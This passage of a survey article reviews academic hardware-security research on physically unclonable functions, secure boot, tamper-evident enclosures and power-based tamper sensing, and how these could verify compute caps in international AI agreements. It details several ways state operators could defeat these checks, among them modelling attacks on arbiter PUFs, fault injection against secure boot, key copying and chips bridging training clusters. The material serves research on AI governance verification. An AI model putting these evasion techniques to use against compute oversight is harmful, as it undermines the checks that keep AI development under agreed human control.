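# Academic hardware-security research and its limited engagement with AI governance

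## What an AI agreement would ask of hardware

Hardware security is the branch of computer engineering concerned with whether chips can be trusted. It covers how to tell one chip from another, how attackers extract secrets from chips or make them malfunction, and how designers can prevent or at least expose these attacks. University laboratories have worked on these problems for decades. AI governance, a much younger field, studies the laws, standards and treaties that might guide how artificial intelligence is developed. The two fields meet in AI agreement verification, which means checking, with evidence the parties accept, that a state or company keeps agreed limits on developing or deploying AI. Little research so far falls in this overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts only a handful of papers between 2023 and 2025 that explicitly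 study the verification of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

Chips matter to an AI agreement because training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, for months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a few companies can make. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them would affect few other chips.

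### Two states and a cap

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, often called FLOPs). Each keeps its chips in its own data centres, and neither will let the other's engineers read its code. Each state is both a verifier, which wants proof that the other complies, and an operator, which owns and physically holds its chips. The verifier would want to know which chips exist, where they are, what software they run and what they have computed. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into or attached to AI hardware that reports on its use or restricts it. There are candidate HEMs for all four questions, though some are better than others.

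A verifier could start from a registry of chip identities to establish which chips exist. A chip can hold a private key, a secret number with which it signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. A chip's identity could also come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or object whose random manufacturing variation gives it a measurable identity that is hard to copy. Either way, the registry covers only the chips that somebody entered in it. Verifiers would need customs records, satellite images and spies to find a secret data centre full of unregistered chips, because no feature of the registered chips will reveal it.

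Location is easier to verify. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which servers at known places send a challenge to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the servers time the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers narrows the area. In practice, indirect internet routes make the estimate much coarser. An operator who delays the replies gains little, since the verifier can presume that a chip it cannot locate is somewhere it should not be. The serious weakness is that an operator who copies the signing key to a second chip can leave that chip to answer from the approved site and move the original elsewhere.

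The basic tool for software is secure boot, which makes a chip start up only with software that carries an approved digital signature. With remote attestation, the device also signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which the verifier can check from a distance. Both work alongside the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. Cloud companies already use TEEs to run a customer's program without seeing the customer's data. A verifier would want to use one to take measurements that the operator cannot falsify.

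The verifier must also measure how much the chips have computed, which is what the cap limits. AI chips already contain performance counters, which tally operations and memory transfers so that engineers can find bottlenecks, but users can reset these counters. O'Gara and colleagues want secure meters that the user cannot reset, together with counters that only go up and keep their value when the power is off. Even with a perfect meter on every chip, the verifier would still have to know which chips worked together, because one training run spreads over thousands of chips and the same chips may do unrelated work in the same week.

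### The vocabulary of attack and tampering

All of these functions depend on secrets and checks inside the chip, which attackers can reach in several ways. A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power draw, timing or electromagnetic emission, that carries information about it. An attacker who records such traces may be able to work out a key. Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly or skips a check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives secure boot as the usual target. An attacker with the device in hand disturbs its supply voltage so that the chip accepts software without a valid signature. The common remedy is to repeat the important steps several times and compare the results. More invasive attackers open the package and image or alter the silicon, and O'Gara and colleagues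 note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools for this are getting cheaper.

The words for protection against physical attack are easy to confuse. "Anti-tamper" covers any measure that makes physical interference harder. Within it, O'Gara and colleagues distinguish:

- Tamper-proof: interference is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant: interference costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all the relevant ones.
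- Tamper-evident: nothing stops the interference, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice it afterwards.
- Tamper-responsive (their word is "tamper-respondent"): the device reacts when it detects interference, for instance by erasing its keys.

Two of these definitions refer to the attacker's budget. The same metal box might be tamper-proof against a start-up but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service, so a claim that hardware is "secure" means little without a specified attacker.

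### When the owner is the attacker

Much of chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders such as thieves, eavesdroppers and malicious software. Under an AI agreement, the likely attacker is the owner, who keeps the chips in its own building for years, unobserved by outsiders, and can buy spares to practise attacks on.

This reversal has some precedent in consumer devices. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions iPhones that refuse unauthorised applications and multiplayer games that use a security chip to stop cheating. In both cases the designer distrusts the person holding the device. But a state that cheats on a training cap has more to gain than a player who cheats at a game, since it might gain a military advantage, and it can assign a national laboratory to the attack.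 The report acknowledges that commercial versions of these protections are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), written with blockchain applications in mind, points out that current trusted execution environments (TEEs) assume that the manufacturer is honest and that anyone with physical access will not attack. An AI agreement between rivals could break both assumptions. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state might help design or make the verification hardware and plant a subtle weakness in it, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. An operator may also fear that a rival's device contains a hidden means of spying on or sabotaging its data centre.

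There is also an engineering gap. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the existing literature concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which draw very little power. AI chips draw hundreds of watts (Petrie and Aarne give up to 1,200 for Nvidia's B200), and a sealed box has to let all of that heat out.

### How much the attacker minds being caught

The CNAS report classifies adversarial settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery, and later work, including that of O'Gara and colleagues, has kept this scheme. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily on cheating but want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care whether they are caught.

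A treaty's verification system should be designed for the covert adversary, a state that wants to cheat and keep the benefits of membership. A state that breaks the agreement openly leaves nothing to verify, as Petrie and Aarne point out. If the operator fears exposure and inspectors can visit, tamper evidence is enough for verification. Tamper-evident hardware probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and CNAS called it a relatively feasible next step when physical inspection is possible.

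If an operator has tampered with a fraction f of its chips, and inspectors open n chips at random and always recognise tampering, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For example, if an operator has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, opening 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Breaking a training cap by a wide margin takes thousands of chips, so cheating at a useful scale would ordinarily be risky.

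This argument is weakest against cheating that needs only a few chips. If 10 of the 100,000 chips were altered, the same 300 inspections would catch the operator about 3 per cent of the time. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a case, in which a handful of compromised devices could bridge nominally separate clusters and pass along the averaged updates that training produces, turning two permitted runs into one forbidden run. Sampling would not help much there, so each chip would have to be hard to break.

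Enforcement demands more of hardware than verification does. If the hardware must block a forbidden run, not just leave evidence of it, designers must plan for a state that renounces the treaty and openly assigns thousands of experts to defeat the protections on its chips. Tamper evidence would not stop such a state, so the chip would have to disable itself before the experts succeeded.

### The flexHEG design

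The most detailed statement of what governance researchers want from hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept that originated with David Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funding agency. The design has two main parts. A small, publicly auditable guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both chips from interference.

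In the stronger versions, data enters and leaves the AI chip through the guarantee processor, an arrangement Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock. The AI chip can then remain a black box, which is useful if its maker won't publish the design or the verifier doesn't trust the maker. The processor encrypts and signs outgoing data, and it can certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact number or anything else about the model.

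Petrie and Aarne work through the training cap in detail. Each guarantee processor begins a session with a fresh identifier and a count of zero, and it keeps a log with one entry per chip. When a chip sends data to another, the log goes with it. The receiving processor compares the two logs entry by entry and keeps the larger figure for each source. The sum over all sources is the compute that could have contributed to a result.

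A single running total would count some operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single counter on A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and show 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the traffic these chips normally exchange.

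An operator could still try to disguise one long run as several short ones by feeding a half-trained model into the next run as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's explanation for such data or a long delay before the system accepts it. This would slow such cheating more than prevent it. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

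The two flexHEG reports set slightly different standards for the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want it to resist even state-level attackers. Petrie and Aarne say that a nation state could probably compromise the best enclosures available today, and for verification they ask only for tamper evidence. The lower standard looks like the realistic one for now.

Timing also explains Petrie and Aarne's interest in parts that engineers could add to existing machines, such as a replacement for the network card. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimate that hardware built into the AI chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, from the day a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started when their report appeared, in April 2025, would get there around 2029 at the earliest.

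### Secure boot, and checks outside the chip

Baker and colleagues start with the agreement and work down to the hardware. They split verification into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for all use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. A cheater would target the task where detection is least likely, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest task. They propose six layers of evidence, each of which could verify compliance on its own in a full implementation.

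| Layer | Source of evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Secure boot and TEEs support trustworthy logs of activity | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | External devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar measurements, plus partial re-running of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
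| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Accomplices may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues rely heavily on secure boot, which belongs to the top row. If a verifier can be sure which system software a chip started with, that software can record the programs the chip then runs, and the record can support a certificate about the workload. They therefore list the development of thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware designs for secure boot, TEE-based computing and on-chip tamper protection as an open task. Chipmakers would then have to adopt these designs in their leading AI chips, and somebody would have to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design by comparing a scan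 of the silicon with the design code. Even with a sound boot process, an operator might still disguise a forbidden program as a permitted one.

The layers in the other five rows would make an agreement less dependent on the AI chip's own security. A network tap or a power meter can check an operator's declarations without relying on what the chip reports about itself, and some versions would work with chips already in service. If the layers really are independent, each can be imperfect. For example, three layers that each miss a violation half the time would all miss it one time in eight.

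It is doubtful that off-chip checks would be independent, because the taps and sensors would sit in the operator's building, within reach of the same engineers. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet built tamper-proof server enclosures or physically secured computing clusters to the required standard. Relying on off-chip checks probably makes the hardware problem smaller, since a small purpose-built monitor should be easier to seal and inspect than a leading AI chip, but both technical approaches remain exposed to the same kind of physical attack. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been peer reviewed, expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until the research makes substantial progress, and they expect the layers that depend on people to be available soonest.

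## Laboratory measurements of physically unclonable functions

A registry of AI chips works only if the operator cannot move one chip's identity to another chip. A manufacturer can store an identifying key in permanent memory such as fuses, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* warns that attackers with imaging equipment may be able to read it. A PUF needs no stored key, because the chip derives its identity each time it starts.

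### From challenge to response

A PUF takes an input, called the challenge, and returns a response that depends on the object's microscopic structure. Before the object leaves trusted hands, a verifier records some challenges with their responses, a step called enrolment. Later the verifier sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the new response with the recorded one.

The early PUFs were optical. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to Pappu and colleagues, who in 2002 used the way light scatters in a disordered material. A laser shines through a small transparent token with glass beads scattered inside it, and a camera records the resulting speckled pattern. The challenge is the position and angle of the beam. To copy the token, a forger would have to place every bead in almost exactly the same position as in the original.

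In the same year, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary chips in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002). Two chips made from the same design differ slightly in how fast signals travel along corresponding wires. The researchers' circuit sent a signal round a loop, on a path selected by the challenge, and counted how often it came back in a fixed time. The arbiter PUF, a closely related design, replaces the counter with a race between two signals through a chain of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals swap tracks. A latch at the end, the arbiter, outputs 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges.

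The SRAM PUF uses a kind of memory that most processors already contain. Each memory cell has two nearly matched halves that push it towards opposite values. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger half sets the cell's starting value, which for most cells is the same every time. The pattern across many cells is the response, and the only challenge is switching the chip on.

Researchers call a PUF "strong" if it has a vast number of challenges and "weak" if it has one or a few. The terms do not describe how well a PUF resists attack, and weak PUFs have resisted attacks better than strong ones.

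### Uniqueness and reliability

To compare two responses, engineers count the bit positions in which they differ, the Hamming distance (HD). Uniqueness is the average distance between different devices given the same challenge, as a share of the response length. For N devices with n-bit responses R₁ to R_N, it is

uniqueness = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ HD(R_i, R_j) / n, summed over all pairs i < j.

*TroPUF* (2026) gives the ideal distance between two devices' responses as 50 per cent, the distance expected between two series of coin tosses. At 0 per cent, all the devices would give the same response. Two devices at a distance of 100 per cent would give exactly opposite responses, so anyone who knew one could work out the other.

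*ioPUF+* (2025) defines reliability as 100 per cent minus the average distance between a device's reference response and later readings of the same device. Telling chips apart does not require perfect reliability. If 10 per cent of the bits in a 128-bit response change between readings, a chip's response differs from its own record in about 13 bits and from another chip's record in about 64.

Gassend and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure, after loading the same circuit into each. Repeated readings of one chip scattered by about 30 parts per million, while different chips varied by 5,000 to 30,000. Warming the chips from 25 to 50°C shifted the raw frequencies by 50,000 parts per million, enough to hide the differences between chips. Taking the ratio of two loops' frequencies on the same chip cut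 this shift to 100 parts per million, because heat slows both loops. They estimated that ten loops could distinguish 10 billion chips, a long extrapolation from published histograms that cover four FPGAs.

### Turning a noisy response into a key

A verifier can tolerate a few wrong bits when it identifies a chip, but a cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless. With a strong PUF, the verifier can usually correct the errors at its own end. A weak PUF's response must never leave the chip, so the chip has to correct it internally, using extra information recorded at enrolment. This "helper data" can be stored in ordinary memory.

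In a simple scheme, the chip picks a random key bit, repeats it five times, and XORs the copies with five response bits to produce the helper data. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the key bit is 1 and the response bits are 10110, the helper data are 01001. If a later reading gives 10010, with one bit wrong, XORing it with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote restores the 1. Engineers call a complete procedure of this kind a fuzzy extractor.

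Suppose each response bit has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The vote fails when at least three of the five bits are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

At an error rate of 0.86 per cent per key bit, a 128-bit key would fail about two times in three, because every bit must be correct and 0.9914^128 is about 0.33. Repetition alone would need 31 response bits for each key bit, nearly 4,000 in all, to bring the failure rate below one in a million. Designers therefore use stronger codes that protect many key bits together and need fewer response bits.

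Helper data also leak a little information. Anyone who reads 01001 in the example knows that the response was either 10110 or 01001. If the memory cells start as 1 more often than as 0, 10110 is more likely because it has more 1s, which gives an attacker a clue to the key bit. This is one reason to check randomness, which *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) lists as a core metric alongside uniqueness and reliability.

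### Why software can imitate an arbiter PUF

Nobody could record the responses to all 2^64 challenges of an arbiter PUF. The trouble is that 65 numbers are enough to determine nearly all of them. Each stage adds a small difference to the two signals' travel times. Every later swap exchanges the signals and so reverses the sign of the difference built up so far. If b_i is the challenge bit at stage i, with 1 meaning "swap", the final difference for k stages is

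Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w_kΦ_k + w_(k+1), where Φ_i = (1 − 2b_i)(1 − 2b_(i+1)) … (1 − 2b_k).

The weights w contain the chip's unknown delays. Each Φ is either +1 or −1, and anyone can compute it from the challenge. The response depends only on the sign of Δ, so predicting it is a linear classification problem, among the easiest in machine learning. Given enough examples, an algorithm finds weights that separate challenges with response 0 from those with response 1, and these weights also predict responses to new challenges.

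Gassend and colleagues anticipated some of this. They measured all 4,096 paths through a 12-stage circuit and found that a model that simply added delays was accurate to within 5 to 30 parts per million, about as good as the measurements themselves. They accepted that such a model might be enough to break simple circuits but expected more complicated ones to resist.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, showed how little data an attacker needs to model a PUF after eavesdropping on it in use or holding it briefly. Their targets included two hardened variants. An XOR arbiter PUF feeds one challenge to several chains and combines their outputs by XOR. A feed-forward PUF uses the state of the signal race partway along to set some of the later stages.

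| Design (64 stages) | Challenge-response pairs | Correct predictions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR of 4 chains | 12,000 | 99% | 3 min 42 s |
| XOR of 6 chains | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Feed-forward, 8 loops | 50,000 | 99.5% (best of 40 trials) | 47 minutes per trial |

Software that predicts an arbiter PUF's responses with 95 per cent accuracy is enough to break it. A real 64-stage arbiter PUF changes about 4.6 per cent of its responses when the temperature shifts by 45°C, and a verifier that tolerates this much error will also accept the software.

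These figures come from simulated PUFs. Rührmair and colleagues drew the delays at random and computed the responses with the same linear formula that the attack assumes, which favours the attack. To imitate real noise, they also flipped some training responses. With 10 per cent flipped and 200,000 pairs, their models of a four-chain, 128-stage design still averaged about 94 per cent accuracy. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later included data from real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013).

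In *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (2015), Becker attacked a commercial wireless identification tag containing a PUF. Measuring four runs of the tag's authentication protocol, which took less than 200 milliseconds, gave him enough data to model the PUF. A card emulator could then pass for the tag.

### Designs offered in reply

Each added XOR chain steeply increases training time, which made adding chains look like the natural defence, but it also increases noise. If each chain is independently wrong 5 per cent of the time, the XOR of six chains is wrong about 23 per cent of the time.

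Becker found that noise helps the attacker. *Design and Evaluate Recomposited OR-AND-XOR-PUF* (2021) explains that an unstable response means the two signals arrived almost together, so Δ is close to zero. Becker used this information to model the chains one at a time and defeated the tags even in an XOR configuration that people had presumed secure.

Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues, of the Freie Universität Berlin, replied with a design in which a vote over repeated races decides each chain's output. Voting removes most of the noise, so the design can use many more chains. They prove that a feasible number of votes keeps the response stable, and they know of no attack based on queries alone that models the result in polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the PUF). The 2021 design mixes in OR and AND gates instead. Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye (2023), in *Active learning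 for fast and slow modeling attacks on Arbiter PUFs*, constructed challenges that reveal very little to an eavesdropper, and others that let someone with free access learn faster than random challenges would. Under an AI agreement the operator has free access, so it would benefit from the faster learning.

Another defence is the controlled PUF, in which surrounding logic restricts the challenges and passes the responses through a one-way hash, a function that is impractical to reverse. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this stops modelling by an attacker who sees only the outputs. An attacker who can probe signals inside the chip still gets the raw responses. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* (2014) introduced less invasive attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs that exploit power draw and timing. Strong PUFs look like a poor basis for a treaty registry when the adversary is a state operator.

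An SRAM PUF has only one response, so an attacker cannot predict it by modelling other responses and has to obtain it physically. Rührmair and colleagues point out that probing a cell's output before the chip stores the value would be enough. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues produced a physical clone of an SRAM PUF. The device is unclonable in the sense that the manufacturing process cannot reproduce the same random variations, but somebody who has learned the pattern may be able to alter a second chip until it matches.

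Making a PUF's response more stable can also make it easier to read. *Research Directions* describes a PUF that applies a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one transistor in each pair permanently breaks down. The response is very steady, but the breakdown leaves a visible mark. Later researchers used an electron microscope to identify the broken transistors and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy. Shielding the chip is the obvious countermeasure, and some laboratories have built enclosures that are themselves PUFs.

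### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

New designs score extremely well on the standard metrics. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) reports an average uniqueness of 50.025 per cent for a strong PUF made from resistive memory, which stores data as electrical resistance. Its reliability figures range from 0.00046 at a current of 105 nanoamps to 0.00071 at 793 nanoamps. If these are the fractions of bits that changed, as their size suggests, roughly one bit in 2,200 changed at the lower current and one in 1,400 at the higher. Key extraction would be much easier at these error rates than at 10 per cent.

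However, these scores are weak evidence of security. The survey *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns that a PUF with high uniqueness and reliability may still be easy to model, as the arbiter PUF proved to be. It also recommends reporting the worst reliability measured across a range of operating conditions. The international standard ISO/IEC 20897 sets out security requirements for PUFs (2020) and test methods (2022).

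### Registering AI chips

If a verifier sent 128 fresh challenges a day to an AI chip containing a 64-stage arbiter PUF, an eavesdropper would have enough challenge-response pairs after five days to model the PUF with 95 per cent accuracy. A weak PUF suits a registry better. At enrolment, the chip derives a private key from its PUF and outputs the matching public key, which is added to the registry. The verifier can then ask the chip for signatures as often as it likes.

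A valid signature is good evidence that the registered chip took part in the exchange, but that chip may not be the one in front of the inspector. An operator can relay the request to the registered chip elsewhere, a weakness that Gassend and colleagues acknowledged for smart cards. The signature also carries no information about what the chip has computed. Gassend and colleagues proposed certificates that a particular computation ran on a particular chip, but these need control logic around the PUF, and the user must trust the manufacturer to vouch for the chip. The secure boot and metering problems therefore remain.

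The hardest question is probably who enrols the chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that the companies that design and make AI chips are mostly in countries allied with the United States. In an agreement between the United States and China, companies on the American side would therefore have made most of the registered chips. Gassend and colleagues called their PUFs "manufacturer resistant", meaning that the maker cannot produce two identical ones. But the maker could still read a key during enrolment and keep a copy.

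A dishonest maker could also replace the PUF with a circuit that computes its "response" from the serial number and a secret formula. This circuit would have uniqueness close to 50 per cent and perfect reliability, so it would score higher than a real PUF on the usual metrics, yet the maker could imitate any chip in the series. *TroPUF* studies a related problem by applying the standard metrics to designs with and without an added malicious circuit, to see whether routine validation can detect the change. *Research Directions* notes that Sanctum, an academic secure processor that uses a PUF, assumes the manufacturer may try to read the secret but will build the chip as designed. Rival states could not comfortably assume that the chip would be built as designed.

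Joint enrolment would help by letting both parties watch each chip generate its key, after inspectors had compared the silicon of a random sample with the published design. *Research Directions* suggests recording a chip's public key in a public ledger once the chip has passed such an inspection. An early paper on the protocol, *Controlled Physical Random Functions* (2002) by Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, showed how a device and a remote user can establish a shared secret even when several parties distrust one another. Chips already in service would be harder to enrol, because inspectors would have to work in the operator's building and could enrol only chips that already contain a suitable PUF.

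### Heat and ageing in a data centre

None of the experiments described here tested an AI accelerator under load. Such a chip runs hot for years, and both heat and wear change a PUF's response. Gassend and colleagues expected ageing to matter much less than temperature or supply voltage, but they left measuring its effect to future studies. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* cites later work that found that PUFs built from oscillating loops lost reliability as they aged. It also cites circuit changes that reduce this loss.

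A modest drift could cause problems at the scale of a treaty. The 31-fold repetition code described above keeps key failures below one in a million when 10 per cent of response bits are wrong. If wear raised the error rate to 15 per cent, about one start-up in 3,800 would fail, so a single restart of 100,000 chips would leave about 26 unable to reproduce their registered keys.

Engineers can allow for some of this by choosing an error-correcting code with a larger margin or by reading the PUF at a controlled temperature. Gassend and colleagues suggested enrolling a chip separately for different temperature ranges. The agreement would still need a rule for chips that fail, because an operator that had swapped a chip could blame the failure on ageing. Operators who could re-enrol failed chips on their own could register substitutes, so the agreement might require inspectors to be present, in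 which case unreliable PUFs would mean more visits.

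## Prototype enclosures that detect tampering

An operator who cannot copy a chip's identity may still open the server and interfere with the hardware around the chip. Banks and cloud companies protect their most valuable cryptographic keys from a similar threat with hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is a computer that constantly checks itself for signs of physical attack and erases its secrets if it detects any.

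The main American certification standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that at level three and above, a device must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its critical secrets. Amazon's key-management module has level-three physical security, with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. IBM's 4767 card reaches level four with voltage and temperature monitors and a sensing mesh around the electronics. Companies do most of this work and publish little about it, so university prototypes supply much of the public test data.

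### A mesh that doubles as a key

HSMs usually surround their electronics with a foil that carries a mesh of fine conductive tracks. A circuit monitors the tracks' resistance, which changes if a drill cuts one. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, calculate how precise the circuit has to be. An attacker who short-circuits a 5-millimetre square of a 100-millimetre-square mesh changes its resistance by about 0.25 per cent. Ordinary temperature changes must affect the resistance by less than that. The circuit also needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could cut the power first.

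Immler, Obermaier and colleagues removed the need for a battery with B-TREPID (2018), an envelope that is itself a physical unclonable function (PUF). The capacitance, or ability to store charge, between the electrodes of its mesh varies randomly from one envelope to the next. At start-up, a circuit derives an error-corrected key from these capacitances, and the key decrypts the device's other secrets. Drilling through the envelope changes the capacitances, so the circuit derives a wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted. Immler and colleagues described a related cover in 2019.

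*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls the central design problem a "dilemma", because the error correction that compensates for heat also hides a small amount of damage. Suppose the code can repair 12 wrong bits and normal temperature changes cause up to 8. An intrusion that flips 4 bits or fewer will then always go unnoticed, and one that flips 12 will go unnoticed when temperature causes no errors.

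According to Götte and Scheuermann, the 2019 design should provide very strong protection, but it limits board area and component height and needs expensive analogue circuitry. The design needs no battery, which is most useful during shipping and power cuts. An AI server that runs for months keeps decrypted secrets in memory, so it would have to measure the envelope continuously while running.

### Radio waves inside the case

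Staat and colleagues, mostly at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, set out to protect a whole server. They placed two antennas inside a closed metal case and sent radio signals from one to the other. The signals bounce off every wall, board and cable, so the strength received at each frequency depends on the exact arrangement of the interior. The system records a reference measurement in a trusted place and compares later measurements with it. If H₀ is the reference strength at one frequency and H the new one, the difference is

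d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²).

The value d is 0 if nothing has changed and 0.2 if the signal has halved. The system averages d over about 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

A robot tested the system by lowering metal needles through pre-drilled holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. The second test ran for ten days on a working server, whose processor alternated between no load and full load about every three hours. This test used a needle 1 millimetre thick, lowered to a depth of 40 millimetres. With the threshold set high enough to avoid all false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, while radio chips costing less than five dollars detected it at 90 to 108.

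The researchers chose the threshold to fit the legitimate measurements, so the absence of false alarms does not establish a false-alarm rate. The 117 holes were also favourably placed, since nearly all the rest of the lid's 170 usable holes lay over a region that the antennas covered poorly. Coverage is weak near the walls too, and Staat and colleagues expect that an attacker could reach the underside of the main board from below. They left some subtler attacks, such as a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, for later work, along with the effects of temperature and shock during shipping.

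Fans cause much of the difficulty in detecting tampering by radio. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues repeated the needle test in a desktop computer, using a 0.3-millimetre needle. They used a much narrower frequency band, because a system that transmits across a 7-gigahertz range may breach radio regulations. They also added a small panel of 64 reflectors that software can switch between two states, and searched for a setting at which the fan had little effect on the signal.

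| Panel setting | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

The panel largely solves the fan problem, but the error rates per measurement are still high. If a system measured once a minute and 2.4 per cent of its readings were false alarms, it would raise about 35 false alarms a day.

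The panel also helps against an attacker who has built a replica of the computer and knows how the needle will change the signal. Such an attacker could transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the panel's setting is secret, the attacker has to guess. In simulations based on the measured signals, the attack then succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time at the most favourable frequencies.

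### Sensing through the power supply

A chip can also monitor the board it sits on. Side-channel and fault-injection attackers often have to prepare a board first, for example by adding a resistor to the power line or removing capacitors that smooth the supply. These changes alter the impedance of the power network, which is how far the voltage drops when the chip draws more current. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) measures this impedance with a circuit on an FPGA. The circuit draws current in pulses at a chosen frequency, senses the resulting voltage drop, and divides it by the change in current. Repeating this at 152 frequencies between 100 hertz and 588 megahertz takes seconds.

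Two sets of measurements taken on different days from the same untouched board differed by at most 1.67 milliohms on average. The researchers compared each kind of tampering with this baseline.

| Tampering | Largest change (milliohms) | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10-milliohm resistor added | 52.08 | 31 |
| Chip package partly polished away, in the dark | 18.49 | 11 |
| Electromagnetic probe held close to the chip, without contact | 13.65 | 8 |
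| Eight small capacitors removed | 5.95 | 3.6 |
| Three larger capacitors removed | 3.83 | 2.3 |

The circuit registered a probe that touched nothing, which is impressive, but the figures compare averages over many measurements and do not show how often a single scan would raise a false alarm. Mosavirik and colleagues made all the measurements at room temperature, and the method cannot detect tampering while the board is switched off. In *BackMon* (2024), Mosavirik and Tajik moved to a newer chip in a system with several boards, varied the temperature, and looked for the tampering needed to expose the back of the chip. *ChipletQuake* (2025) applies impedance sensing to packages that combine several small chips.

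The method would need much finer resolution on an AI accelerator. A chip drawing 1,200 watts at roughly 1 volt takes about 1,200 amps. Keeping the voltage drop within 5 per cent at that current requires an impedance of about 0.04 milliohms, whereas the FPGA circuit resolved steps of 1 milliohm.

### A mesh that moves

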